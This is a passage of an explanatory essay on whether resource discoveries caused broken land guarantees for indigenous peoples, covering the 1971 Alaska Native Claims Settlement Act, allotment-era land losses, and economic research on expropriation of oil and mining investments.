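In one respect, the ruling gives the Gumatj more than American law gave the Sioux who lost their executive-order land east of the Missouri. The Sioux needed a grant from the legislature, but the Gumatj did not, because their native title came from their own laws and customs. Australia's federal government can still extinguish native title through a valid law that provides just terms. The Constitution gives the Gumatj a right to compensation, while Northern Territory landowners' power to refuse a mine comes from the 1976 Act.

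## When did a valuable find lead to a bargain instead of a seizure?

In 1968, the year Australia let a company mine bauxite on Yolngu land, oil companies confirmed a huge oilfield at Prudhoe Bay on Alaska's Arctic coast. The Iñupiat claimed the land around it. Three years later, Congress granted Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. This is the main American case in which a resource find seems to have helped indigenous peoples obtain a guarantee.

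### Claims that nobody had settled

The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. According to Gunn's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (1971)*, neither the purchase treaty nor the laws that made Alaska a district in 1884 and a state in 1958 clarified Native title. Some villages had reserves, but most Alaska Natives had only aboriginal title, a claim based on their long use and occupation of the land.

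This claim was weak in court. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay a Tlingit group for timber it had sold from land the group claimed, because Congress had never recognised their title. Congress could therefore have ended the Alaska claims without paying anyone, whereas it owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills.

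Alaska Natives had bargaining power because their claims could hold up other people's plans. The statehood law let Alaska's government choose about 103.5 million acres of federal land. The state had chosen some 26 million when Interior Secretary Stewart Udall stopped the transfers in 1966, after Native groups protested that it was taking land they lived and hunted on. The groups formed the statewide Alaska Federation of Natives the same year. Walter Hickel fought Udall's freeze as governor, but he had to promise senators he would keep it in order to be confirmed as the next Interior Secretary.

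In September 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for leases around Prudhoe Bay. To sell the oil, they needed an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez, across land that Alaska Natives claimed. Investors were unlikely to put billions of dollars into it if a court might later rule that someone else owned the land under it. In April 1970 a federal judge temporarily barred the Interior Department from permitting construction across about 20 miles of land claimed by Stevens Village. The companies therefore had good reason to want the Native land claims settled.

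EBSCO's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act* lists the oil find and the pipeline plan among the causes of serious negotiations. In the U.S. Congress's *House Conference Report No. 92-746* (1971), the members of Congress who wrote the final bill said they had not considered the pipeline. That is hard to accept at face value, because in the same report they took care to preserve the Interior Secretary's power to approve the pipeline and stopped Natives from selecting land in any corridor he set aside for it.

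But the freeze came before the oil was found, and the state could not get the rest of its land without some kind of settlement. In January 1968, before anyone knew the size of the oilfield, a task force appointed by Hickel proposed giving Natives 40 million acres, with much less money than Congress later paid. Oil probably made Congress act sooner and pay more, but it may have had little effect on the acreage.

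### What the Act granted and what it ended

The U.S. Congress's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act* (1971) extinguished all aboriginal title in Alaska, all aboriginal hunting and fishing rights, and every pending claim based on them. In return, Alaska Natives were to receive 40 million acres. A few villages could instead take full title to their former reserves, which added about 4 million acres. The Treasury would pay $462.5 million over 11 years. Another $500 million would come from a 2% royalty on minerals from state and federal land, and most of that money would otherwise have gone to the state.

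Congress did not want to create new reservations, so it required Natives to form corporations under state law. Village corporations received the surface of 22 million acres. Twelve regional corporations received the minerals beneath it and full title to most of the remaining land. Natives living outside Alaska could form a thirteenth corporation, which received money but no land. Each enrolled person alive on 18 December 1971 received 100 shares in a regional corporation and usually another 100 in a village corporation. Children born later could get shares only by inheritance, much like Osage children born after officials closed the tribal roll.

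The Natives did not get Prudhoe Bay, the most valuable land. The state had selected it before the freeze, and the Act treated such selections as having already ended Native title. The Act also exempted what the state had earned from its 1969 lease auction from the royalty, though that auction had raised nearly as much as the entire cash settlement. Delegates to the Alaska Federation of Natives accepted the terms by 511 votes to 56. The Arctic Slope delegates, whose people claimed the oilfield, voted against them.

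According to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by the federal Government Accountability Office, 78,717 people outside the former reserves shared 39.66 million acres and $976.7 million, slightly more than the sum in the Act. That comes to about 504 acres and $12,400 each. The payment was about $3 for each of the roughly 320 million acres that Natives gave up.

| Regional corporation | People enrolled | Acres per person | Cash per person | Profit in 2010 |
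|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Slope | 3,738 | 1,340 | $12,500 | $164.4 million |
| Doyon (interior) | 9,061 | 1,350 | $12,500 | $15.7 million |
| NANA (northwest) | 4,828 | 470 | $12,500 | $41.2 million |
| Calista (southwest) | 13,306 | 490 | $12,500 | $18.3 million |
| Sealaska (southeast) | 15,787 | 40 | $12,600 | $15.2 million |
| Thirteenth | 4,426 | 0 | $10,500 | Insolvent since 2007 |

Congress divided the cash by population but allocated much of the land by the size of each region. Sealaska's people got little land partly because many of them had already won a court judgment over the southeastern forests.

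Most of the money never reached individuals directly. For the first five years, the regional corporations had to pay at least 10% of it to their shareholders, and they passed about half to village corporations and to shareholders who lived outside the villages. Most people were therefore guaranteed at most about $1,240 of their $12,400.

### Who profited

Some regions had valuable minerals or timber and others had little, so Congress required each regional corporation to divide 70% of its income from these resources among all twelve, according to population. Half of each corporation's share then went to village corporations and to shareholders without a village.

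The Act did not say which costs a corporation could subtract before sharing its income, and the corporations spent most of a decade suing each other over this. They settled in 1982 with a 121-page agreement. *The Grand Compromise* (Schutt and Schutt, 2017), written by two executives of regional corporations, traces the agreement's history from the corporations' own records.

By 2021, the corporations had shared roughly $3 billion under the agreement, according to *Native Corporations Facing Fiscal Cliff* (Brehmer, 2021). Much of it came from Red Dog, a huge zinc mine on NANA's land. NANA received about $2.4 billion from the mine through 2020 and paid about $1.5 billion of that to the other corporations, Data Mine North (2022) reports. The sharing also helped save Calista from likely bankruptcy in the early 1990s, when Calista used its future share to back a bank loan. But the shared revenue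 depends heavily on a few projects, and Brehmer warned that it would eventually fall sharply.

In 2010 the twelve corporations together made a profit of about $368 million on revenue of almost $8.2 billion. Arctic Slope, which produced oil on its own land and had large refining and service businesses, earned 45% of that profit. Several of the corporations relied heavily on federal contracts, and Congress had given the corporations' subsidiaries special advantages in a programme for disadvantaged small businesses, so the settlement land does not explain all of their success.

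Other results were less impressive. At least two regional corporations had declared bankruptcy by the end of the 1990s. Over the five years to 2016, the twelve together made a profit of only about 2.5% of revenue, according to figures in the ANCSA Regional Association's *2017 ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019). They gave more than their profit to shareholders, scholarships and Native charities. A NANA shareholder with 100 shares was due $2,000 in the autumn of 2025, according to NANA's *NRC Shareholder Trust Announces Fall 2025 Distribution* (2025). GAO found in 2012 that many shareholders still lived in remote villages with few jobs and some rural homes had no running water.

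### The ban on selling shares

The 1971 Act banned the sale of shares for only 20 years. After that, outsiders could have bought control of a corporation and its land, much as buyers acquired allotments once federal restrictions on them ended. A Senate committee feared that many shareholders would not have enough business experience by the end of 1991 to prevent such a takeover.

Congress amended the Act before the deadline. The amendments, named for 1987 but signed in February 1988, keep the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Shareholders may also vote to issue shares to Natives born after 1971. By 2012 five regional corporations had done so, and the number of shareholders in the twelve Alaska corporations had passed 111,000. In the findings of its *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, as codified* (1998), Congress said it was acting under its plenary authority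 over Indian affairs, which it used here to strengthen a guarantee.

### Land without a government

The corporations own the land but do not govern it. Alaska's tribes have their own governments, but the 1971 Act left almost all the tribes without a reservation. The consequences became clear in *Alaska v. Native Village of Venetie Tribal Government* (1998). Two village corporations had taken title to a former reserve of about 1.8 million acres and transferred it to the tribe, which tried to collect about $161,000 in tax from a contractor building a school there.

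The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the tribe could not tax the contractor. The land was not "Indian country", where tribal and federal law largely replace state law, because the federal government no longer set it aside for the tribe or supervised it. The people of Venetie owned their land outright but had much less power to govern it than many tribes have over trust land.

Some tribes have tried to regain this power by asking the Interior Department to take land into trust. Doyle (2026) reports in *Interior’s lawyer nixes ‘land into trust’ deals for tribes in Alaska* that the department's position has changed repeatedly between administrations. Under President Joe Biden, it accepted a 787-square-foot parcel in Juneau for the Tlingit and Haida, and Alaska sued. A district judge ruled in 2024 that the department had the authority to take Alaska land into trust but had relied on improper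 considerations in this case. Brooks explained that the ruling could allow tribes to create new Indian country.

In February 2026 the department's chief lawyer withdrew the Biden-era opinion and restored one that opposed such transfers. The Ninth Circuit's *State of Alaska v. Bryan Newland* (2026) then set aside the judge's ruling on the department's authority and sent the case back to her without deciding whether she was right. Meanwhile, the department is following advice not to accept any applications from Alaska.

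### Was it a good settlement?

No other indigenous group in the United States has obtained so much in a single settlement. Alaska Natives received nearly four-fifths as much land as is held in trust for all other tribes and their members. The government has been slow to convey the land, but it had conveyed 96.8% by July 2026, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA) Conveyances* (2026). Jason Metrokin, chairman of the corporations' ANCSA Regional Association, said in a 2013 statement that the Act continued to help Native people pursue self-determination.

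Critics answer that the Act turned peoples into shareholders. Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge, held hearings in villages across Alaska for *Village Journey* (1985). He found widespread fear that Natives would eventually lose their land because corporations owned it, and he recommended transferring it to tribal governments. The Act also ended hunting and fishing rights that many villages depended on for food. Its drafters left out protections that the Senate had approved, saying they expected the Interior Secretary and the state to protect Native hunting. In 1980 Congress gave rural residents priority for subsistence hunting and fishing on federal land, whether or not they were Native.

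The Act's defenders are right about the land and money, especially since the courts would not have required Congress to pay anything. The 1987 amendments addressed part of Berger's fear. But the critics are right that ownership was a poor substitute for self-government, as the people of Venetie discovered.

### Why oil gave Alaska Natives bargaining power

Delay helped the miners in the Black Hills. They needed little equipment and no legal title to start digging, and more of them arrived while the government negotiated. At Prudhoe Bay, the oil companies needed a pipeline to move the oil and earn back the $900 million they had paid for leases, so delay hurt them far more than it hurt Alaska Natives. Standing Rock had much less bargaining power over the Dakota Access Pipeline because the company finished building it while the tribe was still in court.

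Alaska Natives also needed someone to enforce the delay, and Udall's freeze did this by stopping the state from taking more land while they negotiated. The Yolngu had unresolved claims in the same years, but the Australian government approved the mine before any court had ruled on those claims. Political organisation also helped the Alaska Natives, because it let them negotiate as one group instead of village by village.

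The Alaska settlement required other Americans to give up relatively little, because the federal government owned nearly all of Alaska and few farmers wanted the land. Georgia's politicians would have had to refuse land to their own voters to make the Cherokees a similar offer. A higher price usually makes taking land more attractive than buying it, but in Alaska a prompt settlement probably cost less than years of uncertainty over the pipeline.

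Although their claims delayed the pipeline, the Natives had no veto over it. Environmental groups continued to block it in court after 1971, and in 1973 Congress barred most further challenges and authorised construction. Congress could have overridden the Native claims in much the same way.

Alaska Natives could also use this bargaining power only once, because the settlement extinguished the claims it rested on. In May 2026 the federal government tentatively approved transferring about 1.38 million acres to the state, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *State of Alaska Moves to Dismiss Litigation Challenging Federal Decision* (2026). The land lies along the Dalton Highway, which follows the northern part of the pipeline. Environmental groups have sued over the decision, but Alaska Natives can no longer use aboriginal title to delay it.

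## Was more land lost to resource finds or to ordinary demand for land?

The Sioux lost their land because of gold, while oil helped Alaska Natives obtain land. Well-documented cases like these cannot show how often resource finds led to broken guarantees. A useful starting point is the total acreage that Native Americans lost, and the best figures for that cover the years of allotment.

### The land lost under allotment

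Tribes and their members held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million when allotment ended in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. About 60 million of the lost acres were ceded by tribes or bought by the government as "surplus", the reservation land left over once each member had a parcel. Another 27 million were lost under later laws that let heirs sell inherited parcels and let officials end a parcel's trust status without the owner's consent. Many owners then lost their land for unpaid taxes they did not know they owed.

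These two figures add up to 87 million acres, but the foundation gives the total as 90 million. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million. Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how much land remained. A survey that Wilson reproduces in *Indian Land Problems / Land Planning Report* counted 52.1 million acres in 1934, which would make the loss about 86 million.

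No published count seems to break down the lost acres by intended use. But the allotment policy was designed around farming. A report by the Commissioner of Indian Affairs describes it as dividing land suitable for agriculture or grazing and buying the surplus from the tribes. Supporters of allotment also wanted reservations opened to railways, mines and logging, but the surplus laws mainly served settlers.

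Most of the land that remained in 1934 was land farmers did not want. Forest and grazing land made up 92% of it, and less than 7% was ordinary farmland. Of the 34 million acres that tribes still held in common, more than 99% was forest or grazing land. The lost land was probably much better on average, since officials often declared the most productive parts of a reservation to be surplus. Most of the 87 million acres lost was probably farmland or usable pasture, although an exact share isn't available.

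The survey's figures for Idaho, also reproduced by Wilson, allow a comparison between reservations in one state.

| Reservation | Original acres | Share still in Indian hands in 1934 | Farmland and irrigable land as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nez Perce | 760,133 | 15% | 61% |
| Coeur d'Alene | 345,000 | 18% | 57% |
| Fort Hall | 951,885 | 50% | 11% |
| Western Shoshone (Idaho part) | 145,385 | 100% | 2% |

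The two reservations with the best farmland lost more than four-fifths of their area, while the one that was almost all pasture lost nothing. Four reservations are too few to prove much, and the last column describes only the land that remained. Still, demand for farms would produce this pattern.

But the Nez Perce figures start too late to show the effect of gold. An 1855 treaty reserved about 7.5 million acres for the Nez Perce. Prospectors found gold there in 1860, and a new treaty in 1863 cut the reservation by about nine-tenths, leaving the 760,133 acres in the table. The national totals have the same problem because they begin in 1887, ten years after Congress took the Black Hills. A fair estimate has to include these earlier losses.

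### Who received the land

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could obtain public land by living on it and farming it. In *Late Homesteading*, Allen and Leonard (2024) examined nearly 1.3 million homesteads in 16 western states to learn why the government was still giving land away so long after it had secured the West. Of these homesteads, 63% dated from after 1895.

The study used an 1899 compilation of tribal land cessions to classify land as "ceded" if the tribe had received something for it and there was no sign of duress or opposition, and as "taken" if, for example, the government had acted alone or had never ratified the treaty. With controls for soil, terrain and distance to railways, a plot on taken land was 18.5 percentage points more likely to be a homestead from after 1895. The average for all plots was 43.6%. In Montana, 84% of the land set aside for larger homesteads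 was taken land.

Allen and Leonard argue that the government wanted settlers on this land because a tribe might later challenge the taking in court. Once families had built houses there, a tribe that won could expect money but not the land.

These later homesteaders could not claim land known to contain minerals, and several laws kept any minerals under their farms for the government. Much of the land taken on the most doubtful terms therefore went to farmers and ranchers, in places where officials did not expect mines. Americans obtained 270 million acres through homesteading, while miners have obtained title to only about three million acres under the Mining Law of 1872, although they could also work a claim without owning the land.

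How land was used after the government took it does not prove why it was taken. Homesteading was most common on poor land, worth less than the government's usual price of $1.25 an acre. Allen and Leonard cite earlier research that found military strength and politics mattered more than farmland quality in which lands the United States took. Some land may have been lost simply because its owners could no longer defend it.

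### What the statistical studies found

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021), the broadest study of land loss, compares tribes' historical and present-day lands in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. It maps historical lands by county, because many territories overlapped or had shifting boundaries, and uses census maps for present-day lands. Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres and now have recognised land on about 427,000, a reduction of 93.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land.

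The study also measured how much of each tribe's land lies over a geological basin containing oil or gas. Present-day lands are 19% less likely than historical lands to lie over one, or 24% less likely if Oklahoma is excluded. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that tribes ended up on land with less mineral potential.

This difference of four percentage points is small compared with the overall loss. It implies that about 21% of historical land lay over an oil or gas basin, compared with about 17% today. If these averages applied to the total area, tribes would have lost about 95% of their land over basins and 94% of the rest. The calculation is only an illustration, because the averages give small tribes the same weight as large ones, but it suggests that land outside the basins was almost as likely to be lost.

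The study can't show whether resource finds caused the losses. It covers only oil and gas, not gold, coal, copper or uranium, and tribes lost much of the land before anyone was drilling for oil. Most of the historical land had never been reserved for anyone, so losing it did not necessarily break a guarantee. The results for farming are also mixed. Present-day tribal lands are lower and flatter than the historical lands, which should help farmers, but they receive 23% less rain and have nearly two more days of extreme heat a year.

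The evidence on how farm quality affected allotment is more direct. The economic historian Leonard Carlson found in 1981 that the government allotted reservations sooner in states with more rainfall and faster population growth. *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty* (Leonard, Parker and Anderson, 2020) combined an 1885 map of reservations with data on soil and rainfall. Where land was good, the federal government promoted individual titles and settlement by outsiders. It generally left the poorest reservations undivided. Reservations with land of middling quality often ended up with a mix of tribal land, privately owned land and parcels in trust.

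This history seems to have affected incomes long afterwards. In a working version of the study, Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2018) found that Native incomes between 1970 and 2010 were lowest on reservations with a moderate share of prime farmland. In ordinary American counties, better farmland went with higher incomes. They attributed the difference to parcels held in trust, many of which had accumulated so many owners that they were hard to use. Once they controlled for this, good land was associated with higher incomes on reservations too. The study supports the view that farmland quality influenced which reservations the government broke up, but it did not compare the influence of farmland with that of minerals.

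Dippel (2014), in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, connects mineral finds to the way the government created reservations. He found that reservations that forced several independent bands to live together are 30% poorer today than others. Poorer bands might have been more likely to be put together, so he used historical mining rushes, which had pushed bands together for reasons unrelated to their poverty. Gold or silver in a people's homeland gave the government a reason to clear more of it and concentrate the bands on fewer reservations.

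Dippel's method works only if mining rushes affected how the government formed reservations, and his data indicate that they did. This supports the weak claim, that finds made losses more likely or more severe. But he studied the creation of reservations rather than whether the government later kept its promises about them.

No published study appears to test whether resource finds caused most of the broken guarantees. Researchers could do so by matching the dates of the roughly 700 cessions listed in the 1899 compilation to the dates when miners or drillers found deposits. They could then compare how often reserves lost land in the years after a find with how often similar reserves without a find lost land in the same years.

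### Why finds seem more common than they were

Governments often put reserves on land they thought was worth little. *Indians in America*, a newspaper article from 1934, describes 20 million of the remaining 47 million acres of Indian land as desert or semi-desert. In Florida, the 1934 survey classed all but 333 of the Seminoles' 125,880 acres as worthless. If someone finds oil or uranium under such land, the find is the obvious explanation for any later loss because few outsiders had wanted the land before.

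People are less likely to connect a mineral with the loss of land if the land was good for farming. Coal lies under much of Illinois, for example, but tribes had ceded the state by the 1830s, mainly to make way for settlers, and hardly anyone remembers coal as the cause. If farmers had not wanted Illinois, tribes might still have held it when coal became valuable, and it might now be one of the best-known cases of a guarantee broken after a resource find.

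Once farmers have taken the land they want, demand for minerals accounts for a larger share of the threats to the rest. This may be why so many twentieth-century disputes concern oil, coal, uranium or bauxite. The land that is left may therefore face different threats from those that caused most past losses.

The other bias comes from which cases people remember. The Sioux lost more reservation land to homesteaders in 1889 than to the Black Hills Act, but far fewer people have heard of the 1889 loss. Gold and oil make better stories than the slow sale of pasture. Cases involving them are also better documented, because lawyers have more reason to pursue a claim worth millions, and long lawsuits produce documents that historians use.

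### Protected areas and new mines

National parks and nature reserves, like reserved lands, depend on a government's promise to keep an area closed to certain uses. *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (Golden Kroner and colleagues, 2019) documents 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018 in which governments loosened the rules for a protected area, reduced its size or abolished it. Of these changes, 78% had happened since 2000. They removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. About three-quarters of the affected land therefore stayed protected in name, much as the Navajo kept their title while companies mined their land.

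Industrial-scale extraction and development were associated with 62% of the changes. That category includes roads, dams, logging and large-scale farming as well as mines and oil wells, so the share due to minerals alone must be lower, and the figure supports the strong claim less than it seems to. The study also counted changes and did not compare protected areas with minerals to those without.

Location probably explains part of the difference from the American allotment figures. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, found that countries tend to put protected areas on high or steep land far from cities and roads. Few people want to farm such land, so industrial projects are likely to make up a larger share of the threats to it. The same applies to reserves on remote or dry land.

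Demand for batteries and electrical equipment is now adding to the pressure on indigenous land. Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Transition Minerals and Their Intersection with Land-Connected Peoples*, mapped 5,097 projects for minerals such as lithium, copper and nickel and found that 54% were on or near indigenous land. Indigenous peoples manage or have rights to at least a quarter of the world's land, so the projects appear to be unusually concentrated there.

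The word "near" makes that comparison less certain, because the area within a certain distance of indigenous territory is much larger than the territory itself. A widely quoted estimate by the financial firm MSCI put 89% of American copper reserves and 79% of lithium reserves within 35 miles of a Native American reservation. A mine that far away may threaten water or a sacred place, as at Oak Flat, without taking any reserved land. Many of the projects that Owen and colleagues counted may also never become mines. Their figure measures possible future conflict and is weak evidence of why people lost land in the past.

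### How much finds could explain

Comparing acreage gives a rough test of the strong claim. The table lists large American land losses in which a resource find played some part. It deliberately favors the claim by attributing each loss entirely to the find, even the Cherokee removal, which Georgia had begun pressing for before the gold rush.

| Loss | Approximate acres |
|---|---|
| Cherokee land ceded in 1835 | 7.9 million |
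| Land promised in the California treaties, rejected in 1852 | 8 million |
| Nez Perce, 1863 | 7 million |
| Black Hills tract, 1877 | 7 million |
| Utes of western Colorado, 1873–81 | 15 million |
| Colville, Blackfeet and San Carlos Apache, 1892–96 | 2.5 million |
| Total | 47 million |

The Utes first lost the San Juan Mountains to gold and silver miners, then most of their remaining land to miners and settlers. The last three losses came after 1887, so the 87 million acres lost in the allotment period already include them. Prospectors wanted minerals in all three places, although the northern half of the Colville reservation also attracted farmers.

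The earlier losses in the table and the 87 million acres add up to about 132 million acres, and losses involving finds make up 36% of that total. The table omits some smaller finds, but another ten million acres would raise the share only to about 43%. The total also omits all the land that the Creeks, the Choctaw and many other peoples lost before 1887 without a mineral rush, so the true share is probably lower.

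Some of this land would have been lost even without a find, as in the invented example of 100 reserves. If half the land in the table would have gone to settlers within a generation anyway, finds account for about 18% of the total. The share is therefore plausibly between a tenth and a third, with much uncertainty about the Utes, who lost the most land of any people in the table.

The result depends on leaving out hunting grounds outside the reservations. Allen and Leonard repeat a historian's estimate that the 1877 Act reduced Sioux land from 134 million acres to 15 million. If all of that loss were attributed to gold, it would exceed everything lost under allotment and push the share lost to resource finds above half. But a consistent count would also have to include other peoples' wider territories. By the measure Farrell and colleagues used, tribes lost about 1.6 billion acres, of which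 the Sioux loss would be about 7%.

Resource finds probably account for a smaller share of broken guarantees by number than by acreage. Of the roughly 700 cessions in the 1899 compilation, about 400 were in the West, where most of the mining rushes happened. Finds would have to account for nearly nine in ten of the western cessions to make up half of the total, unless they also caused many in the East. Even 50 cessions caused by finds would be only 7% of the total. The count is a rough guide to broken guarantees, because many cessions covered land that no treaty had guaranteed, and the list leaves out promises that governments broke without taking land.

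Resource finds would matter much more if the losses were measured by value instead of acreage. Before adjusting for inflation, ten acres of Ledcie Stechi's oil land were worth as much as the United States paid for about 140,000 acres of Cherokee land. A few square miles over an oilfield could be worth more than a whole reservation of dry pasture. However, nobody seems to have valued all the lost farmland and minerals on the same basis.

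## Why does a promise weaken when the protected asset gains value?

Discoveries of valuable resources probably explain a minority of the acres Native Americans lost, but a discovery could quickly undo a guarantee that both sides had meant to keep. Economists have studied a similar problem among oil and mining companies, which often lose their foreign investments after prices rise. This research helps explain why a discovery endangers a guarantee, and why many guarantees failed without one.

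### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign companies lose bargaining power after they invest. A country that wants a mine has to offer a foreign company good terms, because the company could put its money elsewhere. Once the company has dug the shafts and laid the railway, it can't take them away, so the government can demand higher taxes or take over the mine. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain, an agreement that one side has growing reason to break as the asset becomes more valuable or harder to withdraw. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), Eden, Lenway and Schuler call it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments, though they prefer a version in which the two sides keep bargaining over many policies.

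Indigenous peoples often carried out their side of a treaty first and could not take it back. The Shoshone gave up more than 40 million acres in 1868, and many Californian groups moved to the promised tracts before the Senate had voted. In return, the government owed them protection of the remaining land for as long as the treaty lasted, but it had already received most of what it wanted.

Economists call this a commitment problem. Someone would benefit from making a believable promise, but everyone can see that he will later have good reason to break it. Courts solve the problem for two private companies by enforcing their contract. But a government is both a party to its contracts and their enforcer, as Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin point out in VoxEU. They quote a former head of BP, who said every contract in his business gets renegotiated.

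Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, ask why a government would seize an oil company when it could tax it instead. In their model, the company produces oil more efficiently than the government could, so both can gain if it stays. The oil price changes every year, and the government then decides whether to seize the company. An earlier Russian version of the study, *Цены на нефть и риск национализации* (2008), derives the condition for the government to keep its promise. In simplified form, it is:

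*value of this year's oil ≤ cost of the seizure + present value of the income lost in later years*

The cost of seizing the company includes lawsuits and foreign sanctions. The government also loses income, because the profit it could make by running the fields itself is smaller than the taxes the company would have paid. A price spike raises the value of this year's oil but does not change the cost of the seizure or the lost income, because the model assumes that a high price this year does not predict prices in later years. If the price is high enough, the government seizes the company even though this reduces the total income from the oil.

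Most indigenous peoples lacked the protection a company has when seizing it would reduce the government's income. Miners could extract gold from the Black Hills without Sioux expertise, and the government would lose no tax revenue from the Sioux by taking their land. Only the cost of seizing the land deterred the government, and the gold did little to raise that cost.

### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied similar reasoning to land conflicts between settlers and Native Americans. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* explains that royal charters had granted settlers large tracts that tribes already controlled, so each side had to decide whether to press its claim. In the model, whether they fight or negotiate depends on the relative costs. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, according to The American Conservative, and clear land rights that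 other tribes recognise lower the cost of negotiating. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* argues that the same logic may apply to wars between tribes, although it also allows for the influence of culture and beliefs.

Anderson and McChesney rely mainly on a comparison of treaties and battles. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them, but over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties (Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*). They attribute the change to the standing army established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. A standing army let them pass the cost to taxpayers elsewhere. A book review published by the Independent Institute reports a stronger version of Anderson's argument, in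 which the Army needed someone to fight after the Civil War.

The California gold rush and several later mining rushes happened in the same decades as the Army's growth, so the ratio cannot separate the effect of a larger Army from that of more valuable land. It also counts every treaty as trade, which would include the Treaty of New Echota, even though soldiers later rounded up the Cherokees to enforce it.

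### A worked example

Suppose land is worth 8 to the people who hold it and 10 to outsiders. A sale would create a gain of 2, and a price of 9 would split it equally. If taking the land would cost the outsiders 12, they would lose 2, so they will either buy the land or leave it alone.

Then someone finds gold, and the land becomes worth 100 to outsiders. It is still worth 8 to the holders, who cannot mine it themselves. The price that splits the gain evenly rises to 54, but taking the land still costs 12.

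| Situation | Outsiders' gain from buying | Outsiders' gain from taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the find | 1 | −2 |
| After the find | 46 | 88 |
| After the find, if taking always costs 1.2 times the land's value | 46 | −20 |
| After the find, if the holders can block four-fifths of its value | 46 | 8 |

Outsiders do better by taking the land whenever taking it costs less than buying it. With these numbers, they would switch from buying to taking once the land was worth more than 16 to them, so even a modest find could prompt the switch.

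The last two rows show how the result can reverse. Taking land may cost more as its value rises if a court makes the takers pay the market price, or if the holders can use their new wealth to hire lawyers and win allies. Holders may also be able to block the use of the land, as Alaska Natives did by holding up the oil pipeline. In this example, blocking a little over two-fifths of the value would be enough to make buying the better choice.

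In the table, the holders can still get 54 after the find, but the threat of seizure would probably lower the price. Outsiders would pay up to 12 to avoid a fight, and holders who expected to lose everything might accept almost any offer. If the two sides split the 12 equally, the price would be 6, which is less than the land is worth to the people living on it. Records would show a peaceful sale. The Sioux cession of 1889 was something like this.

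A guarantee can also fail without a discovery if the cost of taking the land falls. Suppose the land is still worth 10 to outsiders, but the cost of taking it falls from 12 to 3. Taking it now yields 7, while buying it yields 1. The Sioux defeat in 1877 lowered this cost, so their farmland became much less safe even if it was worth no more. The model supports the weak claim that discoveries are dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect them to cause most losses.

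### What happened to oil companies

Oil allows a better test than land because it has a world price and newspapers usually report when a government seizes an oil company. In the Russian version of their study, Guriev and colleagues counted 98 seizures in 40 countries between 1955 and 2003. In the version they describe in VoxEU, they counted 73 between 1960 and 2002. Most of the seizures took place in the 1970s. The price of oil, in 2005 dollars, rose from less than $12 a barrel in 1972 to $46 in 1974. Seizures almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed when prices rose again.

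The study compared each year's oil price with the price predicted from the previous year's price and the long-run trend. When oil cost 50% more than predicted, the odds of a seizure roughly doubled. The average risk was only about 2% per country per year, so even in a boom most governments left the companies alone.

Governments were also more likely to seize companies when few institutions could restrain them. Limits on a country's leaders averaged 2.5 on a seven-point scale in years with seizures and 4.0 in other years. The effect of these limits became too small to distinguish from chance in some comparisons that also accounted for literacy, but the effect of price hardly changed.

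*Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) examines 2,468 oil contracts in 38 countries. Many governments depend on oil income and suffer when the price falls. A company could insure them by paying more tax than it otherwise would when the price is low, in return for a larger share of the profits when it is high. But the more insurance a contract provides, the more the government gains by breaking it when the price is high.

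The company also can't tell exactly how much a seizure would harm a particular government. It could offer a large enough share of the income in a boom that no government would want to break the contract, but that would leave less money for insurance in bad years. Stroebel and van Benthem show that both sides may be better off accepting some risk of seizure. Some broken promises may therefore result from contracts that were sensible when signed.

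They found that a rise of one standard deviation in the oil price increased the yearly risk of seizure by 0.84 percentage points. Greater experience of producing oil raised the risk by almost as much, which suggests that a company is safer when the government cannot easily replace it. They excluded countries that produced no oil, many of which Guriev and colleagues had included even though these countries had little to seize. Neither study is an experiment, but both linked higher oil prices to a greater risk of seizure.

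Investors respond to these risks before any seizure takes place. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, found that countries with a record of seizures attract a larger share of their foreign investment in resources, even though resources are the riskiest sector. He attributes this to their governments selling mineral rights cheaply to make up for the risk. Cheap rights can lead to profits that voters later consider outrageous. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in the early 1970s, President Salvador Allende subtracted past profits above 12% a year from the compensation it owed the companies. *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation*, by Engel and Fischer, quotes the speech in which he described this to the United Nations.

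Governments may also give other reasons for a seizure. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2022) recounts how Russia forced Shell to give up control of the Sakhalin-II gas project in 2006, officially because of environmental concerns. Shell's share fell from 55% to 27.5%, at a price observers considered far below market value.

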